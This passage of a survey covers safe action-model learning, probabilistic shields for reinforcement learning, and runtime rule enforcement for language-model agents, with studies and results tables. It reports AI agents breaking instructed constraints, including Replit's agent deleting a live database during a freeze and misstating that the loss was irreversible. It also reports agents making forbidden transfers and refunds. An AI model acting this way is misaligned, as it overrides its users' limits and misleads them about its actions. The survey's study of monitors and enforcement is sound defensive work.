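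A second learner, EPI-SAM, uses some of the evidence that PI-SAM discards. If a literal is false before two consecutive actions and true after them, at least one of the actions must have made it true, even if the record does not show the state in between. EPI-SAM passes the uncertainty about which action did so to a planner, which looks for a plan that works in every possible case. It guarantees that the plan's actions are applicable and that the plan reaches the goal, but to protect P along the way, the user would have to write P into the planning problem too.

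Wrong observations are more dangerous than missing ones. If the camera once reports the gate as shut before and after Fetch when it was open both times, Rule 1 removes "not GateShut" from the preconditions, and the record shows no change to the gate. This one error restores the faulty model that let the dog out.

Juba and colleagues expect their method could handle random, independent errors if every fact has the same error rate or the learner knows each rate. The model would then be safe only with high probability. If the world is also unpredictable and the error rates are unknown and differ between facts, they think safe learning is impossible, because the learner could not distinguish a fact that matters but has a noisy sensor from one that is only correlated with it.

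*Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) presents OHCAM, a learner that handles noisy observations and learns conditional effects from a limited number of interactions. This should make errors in the learned model rarer, but a plan can still violate a protected condition if a single delete effect is missing from the model.

When actions have several possible results, a safe model can no longer guarantee a single next state. *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds* (Juba and Stern, 2022) introduced SAM+, which learns a range for each probability. With high probability, the ranges contain all the true values. A planner could then limit the risk of breaking P by using the worst value in each range.

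Earlier work on learning such models assumed that an action's effects on different facts are independent. *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* (Deng and Juba, 2026) drops this assumption for actions that have only a few possible sets of effects. Assuming independence can make a failure look much less likely than it is, as in Goldman and Boddy's example of the two mountain roads.

The remaining classical assumption is that only one agent acts at a time. *Safe Learning of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations* (Mordoch, Karat and colleagues, 2026) extends safe learning to several agents acting at once.

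### Facts missing from the vocabulary

Recent learners need less information in the records. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) and *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (2026) learn from records that only partly describe the actions and states. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (2026) learns from images with no record of which actions took place. A person must still supply the predicates and the types of object that each action involves, and the paper treats inventing a suitable vocabulary as a separate part of the problem.

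Conservative learning does not protect against facts missing from the vocabulary. Suppose a different gate has a spring that pulls it shut behind the robot, and the spring worked in every record. If the vocabulary included "the spring works", the learner would make it a precondition of Fetch. Without that fact, the model allows Fetch when the spring is broken and predicts that the gate will be shut afterwards. Adding the fact to the vocabulary helps only if the robot can observe it.

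## Shields built from learned dynamics, 2019 to 2026

Safe action models suit actions with a single result. When an action has several possible results, a learner has to estimate the probability of each from a limited number of attempts, and these estimates are almost never exact. A shield that treats them as exact can allow more risk than the user intended.

### How one-step errors add up

The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Suppose that, for every state and action, the model's prediction of the next state is within a distance e of the truth. Then, for any policy,

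| predicted chance of a violation within n steps − true chance | ≤ n × e

The model and the real system can be run side by side from the same state. If their next-state distributions are at distance e, one can draw the two next states together so that they match with probability at least 1 − e. While the runs agree, either both have broken the protected condition or neither has. The runs separate with probability at most e at each step, so with probability at most ne over n steps.

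With e = 0.001 and n = 200, the bound is 0.2. A shield that predicts a 1% risk over 200 steps can then guarantee only that the true risk is at most 21%. Errors of nearly this size can occur. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a violation that the model leaves out, the predicted risk is zero, while the true risk over 200 steps is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

Reducing the bound to 0.01 would require an e of 0.00005. Estimating a single probability even to within e = 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million attempts under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error.

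### Errors in the states the agent visits

The bound assumes that e holds for every state and action the agent will encounter, so a low average error on past data is not enough. Suppose the records come from careful drivers who braked hard on one step in 1,000, and the learned model is exact except for hard braking, where its prediction is off by 0.5. Its average error on the records is only 0.0005. But for an agent that brakes hard on one step in ten, the average error is 0.05. Over 200 steps these errors add up to 10, and a bound above 1 on a probability rules nothing out. Testing the model on held-out records would not reveal the problem, because hard braking is just as rare in them.

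Training for reward makes this worse, because it can steer the agent towards the model's mistakes. Suppose there are 100 shortcuts, each with a 5% chance of a crash. A learner tries each one 50 times and estimates its risk from the observed crash rate. These estimates are right on average, but about eight of the shortcuts will show no crashes, since 0.95⁵⁰ is about 0.077. A shield with a limit of 1% allows only those eight. If shortcuts save time, the agent learns to use them, with a predicted risk of zero and a true risk of 5% on each trip.

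### Assuming the worst within an interval

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace each estimated transition probability with an interval, and their shield assumes the worst values that the intervals allow. They try every action in every state many times in a simulator, count the results, and use the standard Clopper-Pearson formula to convert each count into an interval that contains the true probability with confidence 1 − τ. If the model has ψ possible transitions, all the intervals are correct at once with probability at least 1 − ψτ. The designer chooses τ to make this probability as high as required.

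In the shortcut example, ranges that hold for all 100 shortcuts at once with 95% confidence would put the risk of a shortcut with no observed crashes between 0 and about 15%. A shield with a 1% risk limit would then block all 100. Because the ranges hold jointly for every state and action, the 95% confidence applies whichever ones the agent later comes to prefer. Separate 95% intervals would not protect against selecting lucky estimates in this way.

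The shield also tracks the risk already taken. It starts with a *violation budget* equal to the user's limit. With each action, the agent assigns a new budget to every possible next state. The shield permits the choice if the average of these budgets, under the worst probabilities in the intervals, is no more than the current budget. A state that violates the constraint counts as a budget of 1. Every other state's budget must be at least a computed upper bound on the worst-case risk from that state when the agent acts as safely as possible. This ensures that the agent always has a permitted action.

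Take the robot that crosses a building site under a limit of 20%, with a 10% chance of a crash on each shortcut and on the unavoidable last stage. If it takes the first shortcut, its budget v for the rest of the crossing must satisfy

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × v ≤ 0.2

so v is at most 0.111. The last stage needs 0.1, which fits. A second shortcut followed by the last stage would need 0.19, so the shield blocks it, whereas a separate limit on each decision let the robot take both.

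Now suppose the data show that each crash probability is between 8% and 12%. The shield uses 12%, so a crossing with one shortcut has a worst-case risk of 22.6%. The robot may no longer take even one shortcut on every crossing, but it can still choose its route at random if it takes the shortcut on at most about three in four crossings.

The budget also avoids the conflict Heck and colleagues identified between enforcing such a limit and leaving safe agents alone, because the agent must assign a budget to each possible next state before it learns which one comes next. In their example of two equally likely situations and a limit of 0.5, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to one situation and 0 to the other.

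Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove two main results about this shield:

- *Soundness*: every policy the shield permits keeps the chance of a violation within the limit, for any probabilities inside the intervals. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the limit therefore holds in the real environment too.
- *Optimality*: for every policy that is safe under the worst probabilities, the shield permits one that earns almost as much reward. The loss disappears if the lowest worst-case risks are computed exactly.

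The second result has further conditions, including one on how the model groups similar states. A policy that is safe in reality but not under the worst probabilities the intervals allow may stay blocked until more data narrow the intervals. Another theorem bounds the resulting loss of reward. One version of this bound, like the bound above, contains a number of steps multiplied by the model's error. If the intervals are correct, modelling error therefore reduces reward but not safety.

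Shields built from learned dynamics can be correct only if the model includes every possible result of each action. No number of samples can prove that an unseen result is impossible, so the designer must either know in advance which transitions can occur or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. Suppose the model has 1,000 states and four actions, the assumed minimum probability is 1%, and an action has produced the same result every time. By the Clopper-Pearson formula, ruling out a second result with 95% confidence overall takes about 1,900 samples of each action in each state, or 7.5 million in total. If a vehicle's brakes fail once in 10,000 attempts, the 1% assumption is false and the guarantee no longer applies. Leaving that failure out of the model is the probabilistic counterpart of leaving an effect out of an action model.

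The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide to construct any shield that met the limit. Agents with an interval-based shield stayed within the limit and earned more as the samples increased. Agents whose shield treated the observed frequencies as exact often earned high rewards but frequently broke the limit at small and moderate sample sizes. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, with three random seeds, so the measurements could easily miss a small excess, and the assurance that agents stay within the limit comes mainly from the theorem.

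### Exploring before there are data

A designer can try dangerous actions in a simulator without consequences, but collecting the samples from a real machine would mean taking those actions before there was a shield to block them. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that gathers all its data by acting, so violations during training count. They assume the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are.

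In their method, the agent acts under the current shield and records what happens. After every 1,000 episodes, a program re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield. By default, the shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 95%, even under the worst probabilities in the intervals. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose predicted safety is within one percentage point of the best.

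At the start there are no data, so almost every action looks unsafe. The shield cannot distinguish a known dangerous action from an untried one. If it blocks both, the agent never collects the data that would show which untried actions are safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on about one step in twenty and choose at random among all actions. Without this, the agent stopped exploring once the shield had found one acceptable route, and in two of the five test environments it missed better ones.

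The method does not guarantee safety during training. One of the tested estimators produces intervals with a proven confidence level, but the default estimator does not. Even with the proven intervals, the unshielded steps would break the guarantee. The results are therefore empirical, averaged over 100 runs of each configuration.

In most environments, the adaptive shield allowed about as many violations during training as a shield given the true probabilities. The table shows how the policies performed at the end of training in two environments. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of slipping into an unsafe state, then follows the road for 100 steps. In "gravity", it visits checkpoints near a gravity well and must not fall in. The first figure is the reward and the second is the chance of a violation per episode, which Brorholt and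 colleagues calculated from the true model.

| Shield | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.57, 40.1% | 30.35, 99.2% |
| Looks 25 steps ahead | 9.57, 40.1% | 22.16, 21.5% |
| Looks 75 steps ahead | 9.57, 40.1% | 13.55, 6.9% |
| Looks 100 steps ahead | 5.12, 0.0% | 8.27, 4.0% |
| Looks 200 steps ahead | 5.12, 0.0% | 1.24, 1.5% |

A shield that did not look far enough ahead had no effect in crossroads. Looking further ahead made the agent safer in gravity, but uncertainty about the probabilities then accumulated over more steps, and the shield counted that uncertainty as risk. A shield with the true probabilities allowed a reward of 19.86 in gravity with a 4.5% chance of a violation. The adaptive agent did not know the probabilities, so it earned less than half that reward at a similar level of safety.

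Caution did not always make the agent safer. In a third environment, where an aircraft must avoid another that changes altitude at random, the final policy had an 8.3% chance of a violation. The agent had found an imperfect route early and flown it often, so its intervals for that route were narrow. Other routes had wide intervals, so they looked worse, and the shield kept the agent on the first route even if a safer one existed.

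An *optimistic* shield, which assumes the best probabilities in each interval, avoids this problem. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, an optimistic shield allows the action, while a cautious one blocks it. Trying the action improves the estimate but may cause violations. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it during training.

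### Separate data for building and certifying a safe set

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to start learning in a safe set of states supplied in advance. Each state comes with actions that keep the agent inside the set with high probability, and the set can grow as data arrive.

They use a probabilistic version of the controlled invariant set. From every state in such a set, some policy keeps the agent inside it for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. Their method computes a cautious estimate of this probability by working backward from the last step. At each step, it subtracts a margin from the estimated chance of staying in the set, and the margin is larger where there are few relevant data. The method then removes states whose estimate is below 1 − ε and repeats the process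 until the set stops changing, as is done for an ordinary controlled invariant set.

With continuous positions and speeds, the agent almost never visits the same state twice, so the method has to generalise. Hashimoto and colleagues assume that the system is a *linear Markov decision process*, in which the chance of landing in any region is a weighted sum of known features of the current state and action, with unknown weights. Data from one state then help to estimate the chances in another, and the theorem's margins hold for every state. This guarantee fails if the features cannot represent the real dynamics.

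Searching for a set creates the same selection problem as searching for shortcuts. Among many candidate sets, the search favours those that look safe in the data, and some do so by luck. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore build a tentative set from one dataset and test it on a separate dataset. The agent adopts the set only if the test data confirm every state in it. In the shortcut example, trying the eight apparently safe shortcuts another 50 times each would produce about 20 crashes.

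They prove that a set that passes the test has the required property with the chosen confidence. The proof requires the two sources of data to be independent, so the test data must come from fresh runs under a fixed policy that does not depend on the current shield or anything else the agent has learned. Test runs on a real machine would therefore need other protection, such as the initial shield. Each new set also needs new test data, and each test has its own chance of error. With ten independent tests at 95% confidence each, the chance of at least one error could be as high as 40%.

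To try the method, Hashimoto and colleagues modified Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. They removed the usual barriers so that the car could leave the permitted range of positions and speeds. They ran two learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA, 30 times each with and without the shield:

| Algorithm | Runs with no violation, unshielded | Runs with no violation, shielded | Runs that reached the goal, unshielded | Runs that reached the goal, shielded |
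|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9 | 30 | 23 | 28 |
| SARSA | 9 | 30 | 23 | 20 |

Returns during training were on a similar scale with and without the shield. The SARSA agent reached the goal less often, probably because it needed speed to climb the hill and the shield restricted its actions near the edge of the safe set.

The 30 safe runs do not confirm the theorem, because the researchers controlled the safety margin with a tuning parameter rather than the confidence level in the proof. Thirty runs without a violation are also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10% per run.

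### Recovery controllers and Gaussian processes

Shields for continuous systems can also check whether the agent could return to safety after its next action. In 2019 Jaime Fisac and colleagues published a framework for systems with uncertain dynamics that computes a safe region and overrides the learned policy at the region's edge. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead starts from a smaller safe region and a simple backup controller that can return the system to it.

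The method predicts motion with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives both a best estimate and a measure of its uncertainty, which grows with distance from the recorded data. When the learned policy proposes an action, the shield does the following:

1. It predicts the state after that action, as an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with very high probability.
2. It predicts the ellipsoids for the next N steps, assuming that the backup controller takes over.
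3. It allows the action if every ellipsoid stays inside the permitted states and the last one lies inside the safe region.
4. Otherwise, it uses the backup controller immediately.

This lets the agent leave the small safe region as long as it can return. If the tolerated risks of the individual steps add up to ε, the chance of a violation over the whole run is at most ε.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. The supplied region must be invariant under the backup controller, whatever disturbances occur. The real dynamics must not change abruptly between neighbouring states, and the Gaussian process's stated uncertainty must cover its actual errors. The true distribution must also be close enough to normal for the ellipsoids to be adequate. These assumptions could fail on a patch of ice, for example. If all the records come from the dry road around it, the model may predict braking on the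 ice with too little uncertainty because it has plenty of data nearby.

The method trains the policy on short runs simulated with the same Gaussian process that the shield uses to check actions. Training can therefore favour actions that the model wrongly predicts to be both rewarding and safe, and the shield may then allow them. The model's uncertainty grows away from the data, which protects against this only if the model is well calibrated. Goodall and Belardinelli report temporary violations early in training, before the model was well calibrated. At the end of training, the policy was still unsafe without the shield.

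The tests covered ten control tasks. Two of the comparison methods, CPO and PPO-Lag, learn from penalties and limit violations only on average. Another, DMPS, is a shield that knows the exact dynamics, and for this method Goodall and Belardinelli removed all disturbances and sensor noise. The table gives the average return and the measured chance of a safe episode at the end of training for four of the tasks:

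| Task | Gaussian-process shield | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 91.3, 100% | 81.2, 100% | −30.4, 99.5% | 73.2, 88.4% |
| Balance a pole at a set speed | 30.7, 100% | 65.1, 100% | 152.0, 98.0% | 171.0, 81.1% |
| Second obstacle course | 22.9, 100% | 20.2, 100% | 15.3, 93.9% | 34.2, 0% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000, 100% | 1,000, 100% | 1,005, 97.6% | 624, 0% |

The Gaussian-process shield had no violations at the end of training in any of the ten tasks, averaged over five runs. The theorem's lower bounds ranged from 90% to 99%, so the measured results exceeded the guarantee. But staying safe could greatly reduce reward, as in the pole-balancing task.

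The method depends heavily on the backup controller. In the hopping robot test, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot, which earned 1,000 points for staying upright. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute such limits to the backup controller and the size of the safe region. Finding a large enough region for a robot that repeatedly touches and leaves the ground is still an open problem. Gaussian processes also require heavy computation with more than about 20 state variables.

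### Learned backup policies and latent models

The backup controller can also be learned rather than designed by a person. In *RECREG* (2026), Goodall and Belardinelli train a task policy that pursues reward together with a backup policy that minimises the chance of ever breaking the protected condition. The shield allows a proposed action if the chance of a violation is below the tolerance for that step, assuming the backup policy takes over afterwards. Otherwise the backup policy acts. As with some earlier shields, the condition can cover a sequence of events.

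RECREG has three modes, which differ in what the designer knows:

- In the exact mode, the designer supplies all the transition probabilities, and the agent is safe from the start of training.
- In the model-based mode, the agent estimates the probabilities from data and checks each action over a limited number of future steps, which gives a statistical guarantee.
- In the model-free mode, the agent learns the risk of each action directly, without predicting the next state. The guarantee is that the estimates eventually converge.

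Only the first mode offers safety before any data are collected, and it does so by assuming knowledge that would otherwise come from the data. The proof that the constraint is satisfied also assumes that the backup policy can meet the overall limit from every starting state, which may not be true early in that policy's training.

Goodall and Belardinelli outline a version for environments with too many states to list. It is based on DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that trains its policy on simulated futures. DreamerV3 compresses each observation, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called a *latent state*, and a neural network learns to predict how those numbers change. Shields of this type simulate futures as sequences of latent states and replace the proposed action if too many of those futures contain a violation.

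A shield that uses a learned latent model can fail in more ways than a shield based on a list of states. The compression may discard a detail that matters, such as a small obstacle, or the network may predict the wrong motion. The shield may also misclassify a predicted future, because it learns from examples which latent states break the protected condition. An agent that has never caused a violation has no examples of its own violations to learn from, so preventing all early violations could leave the shield unable to recognise one.

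Simulation also measures small risks poorly. If 100 simulated futures contain no violation, the model's own predicted risk could still be about 3%. To confirm with 99% confidence that this risk is below one in 100,000, the shield would need about 460,000 simulated futures for each decision, according to a formula that Goodall and Belardinelli quote in their work on Gaussian processes. (They give the figure as 46,000, a tenth of what the formula yields.) Simulating more futures makes the estimate of the predicted risk more precise but does not reduce the difference between the model and reality.

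That difference is hard to bound for a latent model. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute their intervals by counting how often each listed state follows another, but a neural network's latent states are not a list that can be sampled exhaustively. They note that existing shields built on learned latent representations generally lack guarantees based on a finite amount of data. Goodall and Belardinelli's guarantee for the DreamerV3 version of RECREG depends on the model being correctly calibrated. They report that this version reliably reduced violations and achieved good returns compared with similar DreamerV3-based methods. They measured this reduction in experiments, while their proofs concern environments whose states can be listed.

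## Constraints on agents driven by language models, 2023 to 2026

A shield can block an action only if some model predicts that the action is unsafe. Many agents built on language models have no separate model to make that prediction. A *language model* (often called an LLM, for "large language model") is a neural network that continues text. To turn it into an agent, a developer connects it to *tools*, such as a command line, a customer database or a robot arm. The language model writes a *tool call*, which names a tool and gives its inputs. An ordinary program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the language model then writes the next call.

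A developer can give such an agent a protected condition in two ways. The simpler is to put it in the instructions, for example "do not delete customer records". This makes a forbidden call less likely but cannot rule it out, because the instruction is only part of the text that the language model continues. The other way is to place a separate program between the language model and its tools, which checks each proposed call and runs it only if it passes. This exclusion test works the same way whatever the language model writes.

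### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, Fortune). Lemkin said he had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), a report from The Register archived in the AI Incident Database. He called the freeze a "code and action freeze", according to Tom's Hardware.

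Replit recovered the data, according to a press account on a Spanish university blog, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent's statement that the deletion was irreversible.

As far as these reports show, the freeze was only an instruction. A check outside the language model could have refused any call that would change the live database during the freeze. The check would have had to determine whether the freeze was on, whether the call would reach the live database or a test copy, and whether the call would change data. The user can set a switch for the freeze, and the connection settings identify the database. It is harder to predict whether a call will change data. A command to delete a named table is easy to recognise, but a coding agent can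 also run a script whose name doesn't indicate what it does.

The developer could avoid the need for that prediction by withdrawing the agent's permission to write to the live database during a freeze. The database would then reject the change whichever command caused it. A rule like Weld and Etzioni's, which allows a deletion if there is a backup, might have permitted this deletion.

### How often instructions fail

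Several studies have measured how often agents break rules in their instructions. In *CCTU* (2026), a set of tool-use tasks with constraints such as a maximum number of calls, every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of the tasks. The worst, DeepSeek-V3.2, did so in 87%. *CCTU* suggests that models overlook limits on the number of calls because training rewards them for completing tasks by trial and error.

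*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested customer-service agents on τ-bench, which simulates a shop and an airline with written policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93% of the shop tasks and 70% of the airline tasks, and GPT-5 did about as well. Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 shop tasks in which the customer asks for something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 24% of these and GPT-5 in 71%. In one case, Claude tried to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account, although the customer had paid by credit card and the policy did not allow the switch.

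A model's written answers may not predict whether it will follow a rule when it acts. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B never gave written advice that broke the rules. When it had tools, it attempted or made forbidden transfers in 63% of the ordinary scenarios and 85% of the ambiguous ones.

Long tasks add to the problem. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports, from 4,416 trials with simulated tools, that instructions not to do something lose their effect over long conversations, while instructions to do something keep theirs. Most protected conditions are of the first sort. Repeating the rule does not fully solve this, since agents in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) still broke constraints that they received again at every step. A monitor that predicted violations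 and intervened lowered the rate in all three test environments without a significant loss of performance. (The researchers chose models weak enough that violations would not be rare.)

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, tested agents on tasks they could not complete without breaking a documented constraint. A planner with a hard constraint would report that these tasks have no solution. Making the agents more persistent raised the violation rate from 29% to 58% across four models. The rate returned to roughly its original level only when the user asked for the basis of each action before allowing the next.

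### Rules for tool calls

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives users a small language for writing rules that a program enforces. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, a rule may apply before any bank transfer, check whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, ask the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, run a preset action or have the language model reconsider. Evaluating the checks takes a few milliseconds.

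Wang and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated household robot with ten categories of dangerous task. Without rules, the robot completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category. With the rules, it completed none, while its success on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. They wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks being tested, so the result shows that rules can cover known dangers but is weaker evidence about new ones.

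One rule lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects listed as suitable, such as houseplants. Like the action constraints in PDDL, the rule works without an effect list, because it does not predict that a laptop will get wet. But it does not protect the laptop if the robot knocks over a full mug next to it.

Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, enforces rules about the sequence of calls and the contents of a database. For example, the agent must identify a customer before it looks up an order, and the order must belong to that customer. Agent-C adds each proposed call to the record of earlier calls and uses a logic solver to test whether the extended record breaks a rule. If it does, the language model must generate a different call. After too many failures, Agent-C issues a harmless error message instead.

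The Agent-C paper proves that if the record satisfies the rules before Agent-C releases a call, it still satisfies them afterward. Agents with Agent-C followed the policy in every test. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, followed it in 38% of the shop tasks with instructions alone and 84% with AgentSpec. Agent-C also raised the share of shop tasks that this model completed within the rules from 26% to 53%, because the agent can look for a permitted call after one is blocked.

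Blocking calls one at a time can leave an agent stuck, and it cannot make the agent do something later, such as read a file back after writing it. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the language model write a branching plan first. A program tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules, and returns any errors for the language model to repair. For example, it rejects a plan to cancel an airline booking if the plan never checks whether the passenger has already flown. During execution, a monitor also checks each call, and if it blocks one, the agent can consult the plan for another path.

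The table gives their results for Claude Opus 4.6. The first figure is the share of tasks with no violation, and the second is the share of tasks completed without a violation.

| Tasks | Instructions only | AgentSpec | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 82.0%, 52.0% | 86.0%, 56.0% | 100%, 88.0% |
| Shop (114) | 87.7%, 46.5% | 88.6%, 37.7% | 100%, 90.4% |
| Files and documents (43) | 55.8%, 11.6% | 46.5%, 9.3% | 100%, 18.6% |

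Enforcement reduced task completion on the third set from 30.2% with instructions alone, ignoring violations, to 18.6% under Soteria. The monitor was also essential. In a separate test with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, verified plans alone left violations in 20% of tasks, partly because the agent can depart from its plan.

He and colleagues calculate the 100% figures by counting violations of the same formal rules that the monitor enforces, so a correctly working monitor will score 100% even if the rules misstate the policy. While auditing their results, they corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones. The proofs about plans also assume that each tool behaves as its description says. If a tool's result doesn't match its description, the monitor aborts, but only after the tool has acted.

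*PowerLens* (2026) describes an agent that saves power on a phone, sometimes by switching off services the user needs. Checking its decisions against rules reduced violations from 17.0% to 0.59%. The remaining violations involved combinations of settings that the rules did not cover. *ContextCov* (2026) turns the instruction files of coding agents into executable checks. These checks raised compliance from 67% to 88%, whereas having a language model criticise the work lowered it to 50%.

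Agents usually do not repeat a call after it is blocked. In *AgentLTL* (2026), models that were warned about a blocked call repeated it at most about 4% of the time, and the rate varied with the type of rule.

### Translating rules into logic

Someone has to translate a policy from ordinary language before a program can enforce it. A mistake in the translation makes the checker enforce the wrong condition, even if the action model's predictions are perfect.

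Language models can do some of the translation. In 2023, the LLM+P system used a classical planner that read PDDL and, as He and colleagues note, produced sound plans. The plans were sound only for the problem as described in the PDDL file. Other systems translate rules into linear temporal logic (LTL).

A translation has to get the rule's logical structure right and also its *grounding*, which matches the words of the rule to the facts or tools that the checker can observe. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English and Walker, 2025) found that existing systems were good at the logic but poor at the grounding.

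Language models can write formulas that are grammatically valid but have the wrong meaning. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o produced a formula with the correct meaning for only 8% of requirements, or 15% after seeing five examples. With the examples, 78% of its formulas were grammatically valid, so most of the wrong ones would have passed a check of syntax alone. The main error was using names that did not match the supplied context. The paper's own system produced the correct meaning for 28% of requirements. GPT-4o is an old model by 2026 standards, and these requirements were deliberately complex.

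Results are much better on some other tests. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models translated most requirements perfectly or nearly so, but several reversed the "if" and "then" parts of the same requirement. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that accuracy fell more consistently with the size of the formula and the depth of its temporal operators than with the length of the sentence.

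The database freeze shows what a reversed rule would do. The correct rule is

always (if the freeze is on, then the call does not write)

and the reversed rule is

always (if the call does not write, then the freeze is on)

The reversed rule allows the agent to write during a freeze because the rule's "if" part is false. Outside a freeze, it blocks every call that only reads data. The developer would probably notice this quickly, because the agent could hardly do any work. A grounding error is easier to miss. If "write" covers the database tool but not the command line, the logic is correct and normal work continues, but a script can still delete the data.

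Wang and colleagues tested translation by having OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules, which stopped 87% of risky code in new test cases. Some rules covered only the sensitive files named in the examples and missed similar ones. For the household robot, they report a precision of 96% and a recall of 71%, which by the usual definitions means that few of the blocked tasks were safe but 29% of the dangerous ones got through. One rule did not check whether a candle was lit, and another banned all pouring, even to water a plant.

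People also lose parts of a rule when they write formulas by hand. The shop policy in Kamath and colleagues' tests allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Their formula accepts any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card". The formula itself does not check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, although the refund tool may.

### A lunar rover with an unreliable planner

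A rule about calls does not help if the checker has false information about the world. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a simulated rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo near the Moon's south pole. A language model plans the work, and a separate program, the executor, determines which actions may run.

In one mission, a power unit has failed because of a faulty module, and the spare listed in the inventory is faulty too. The only good modules are in units that are switched on, and removing one permanently damages its connector, so the rover needs approval from Earth. A reply takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon drop below the horizon. A planner that assumed approval could do permanent damage before the reply arrived.

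The executor keeps its own record, in which each fact is true, false or undecided. The record starts with facts that people have surveyed, such as the positions of the equipment. After that, only measurements can change it. A sensor reading sets a fact to true or false. After an action, the executor uses measurements to judge whether each listed effect occurred, and marks the effect undecided if the evidence is inconclusive. The planner can read the inventory, but neither the inventory nor the planner's output can change the record.

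The executor treats two classes of action differently:

- A *reversible* action may run unless the record shows that one of its preconditions is false.
- An *irreversible* action may run only if the record shows that all of its preconditions are true.

The rover may therefore try to fetch a spare from the shelf listed in the inventory, since a wrong guess only wastes time. Removing a module from a live unit is irreversible, so if approval is still undecided, the executor sends a request to Earth. It generally looks for the least demanding set of sensor readings that can settle the undecided preconditions before their deadlines. If no such set exists, or Earth refuses, the rover stops in what Huang and colleagues call a certified hold. They prove that, under a further condition on what the sensors can observe, no other policy that acts only on verified facts could still carry out the blocked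 action.

### Why the planner's false beliefs do no harm

The safety theorem states that no irreversible action starts while one of its preconditions is false, whatever the planner proposes and however many inventory entries are wrong. It rests on these assumptions:

- The surveyed facts are true at the start.
- Sensor readings are correct, and so is every definite judgement about an effect.
- An action changes only the facts listed as its effects, though it may fail to achieve some of them.
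- A reversible action that starts with a false precondition stops without changing anything.
- Only a known set of equipment facts can change without the rover's involvement. The rover reads all of them immediately before each action, and none changes between the reading and the action.

The proof is by induction. Every definite entry in the record is correct at the start. A sensor reading adds only correct entries. After an action, the executor updates the listed effects with correct judgements or marks them undecided, and the action changes no other facts. Fresh readings cover the equipment facts that can change by themselves. Every definite entry is therefore still correct when the executor checks the next action. An irreversible action can run only if each precondition has a "true" entry, so all its preconditions hold.

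The planner can only propose actions. If it generates a false claim, such as that Earth has approved the removal or that a spare module exists, the claim can waste time or lead to a plan that fails, but it cannot serve as the evidence required for an irreversible action.

### Tests of the rover

Huang and colleagues compared this method with two simpler rules, one that verifies every action's preconditions and one that runs any action unless a precondition is known to be false. They tested all three in quick simulations with randomly sampled errors and in a detailed physics simulation, where DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the planner. They counted an action as hazardous if it was irreversible and started while a precondition was false.

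| What the executor verifies | Quick trials with a hazardous action, correct sensors | Successful detailed runs, out of 27 | Median mission time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 0% | 25 | 1,098 s |
| Only irreversible actions | 0% | 25 | 991 s |
| No action | About 7% | 24 | 801 s |

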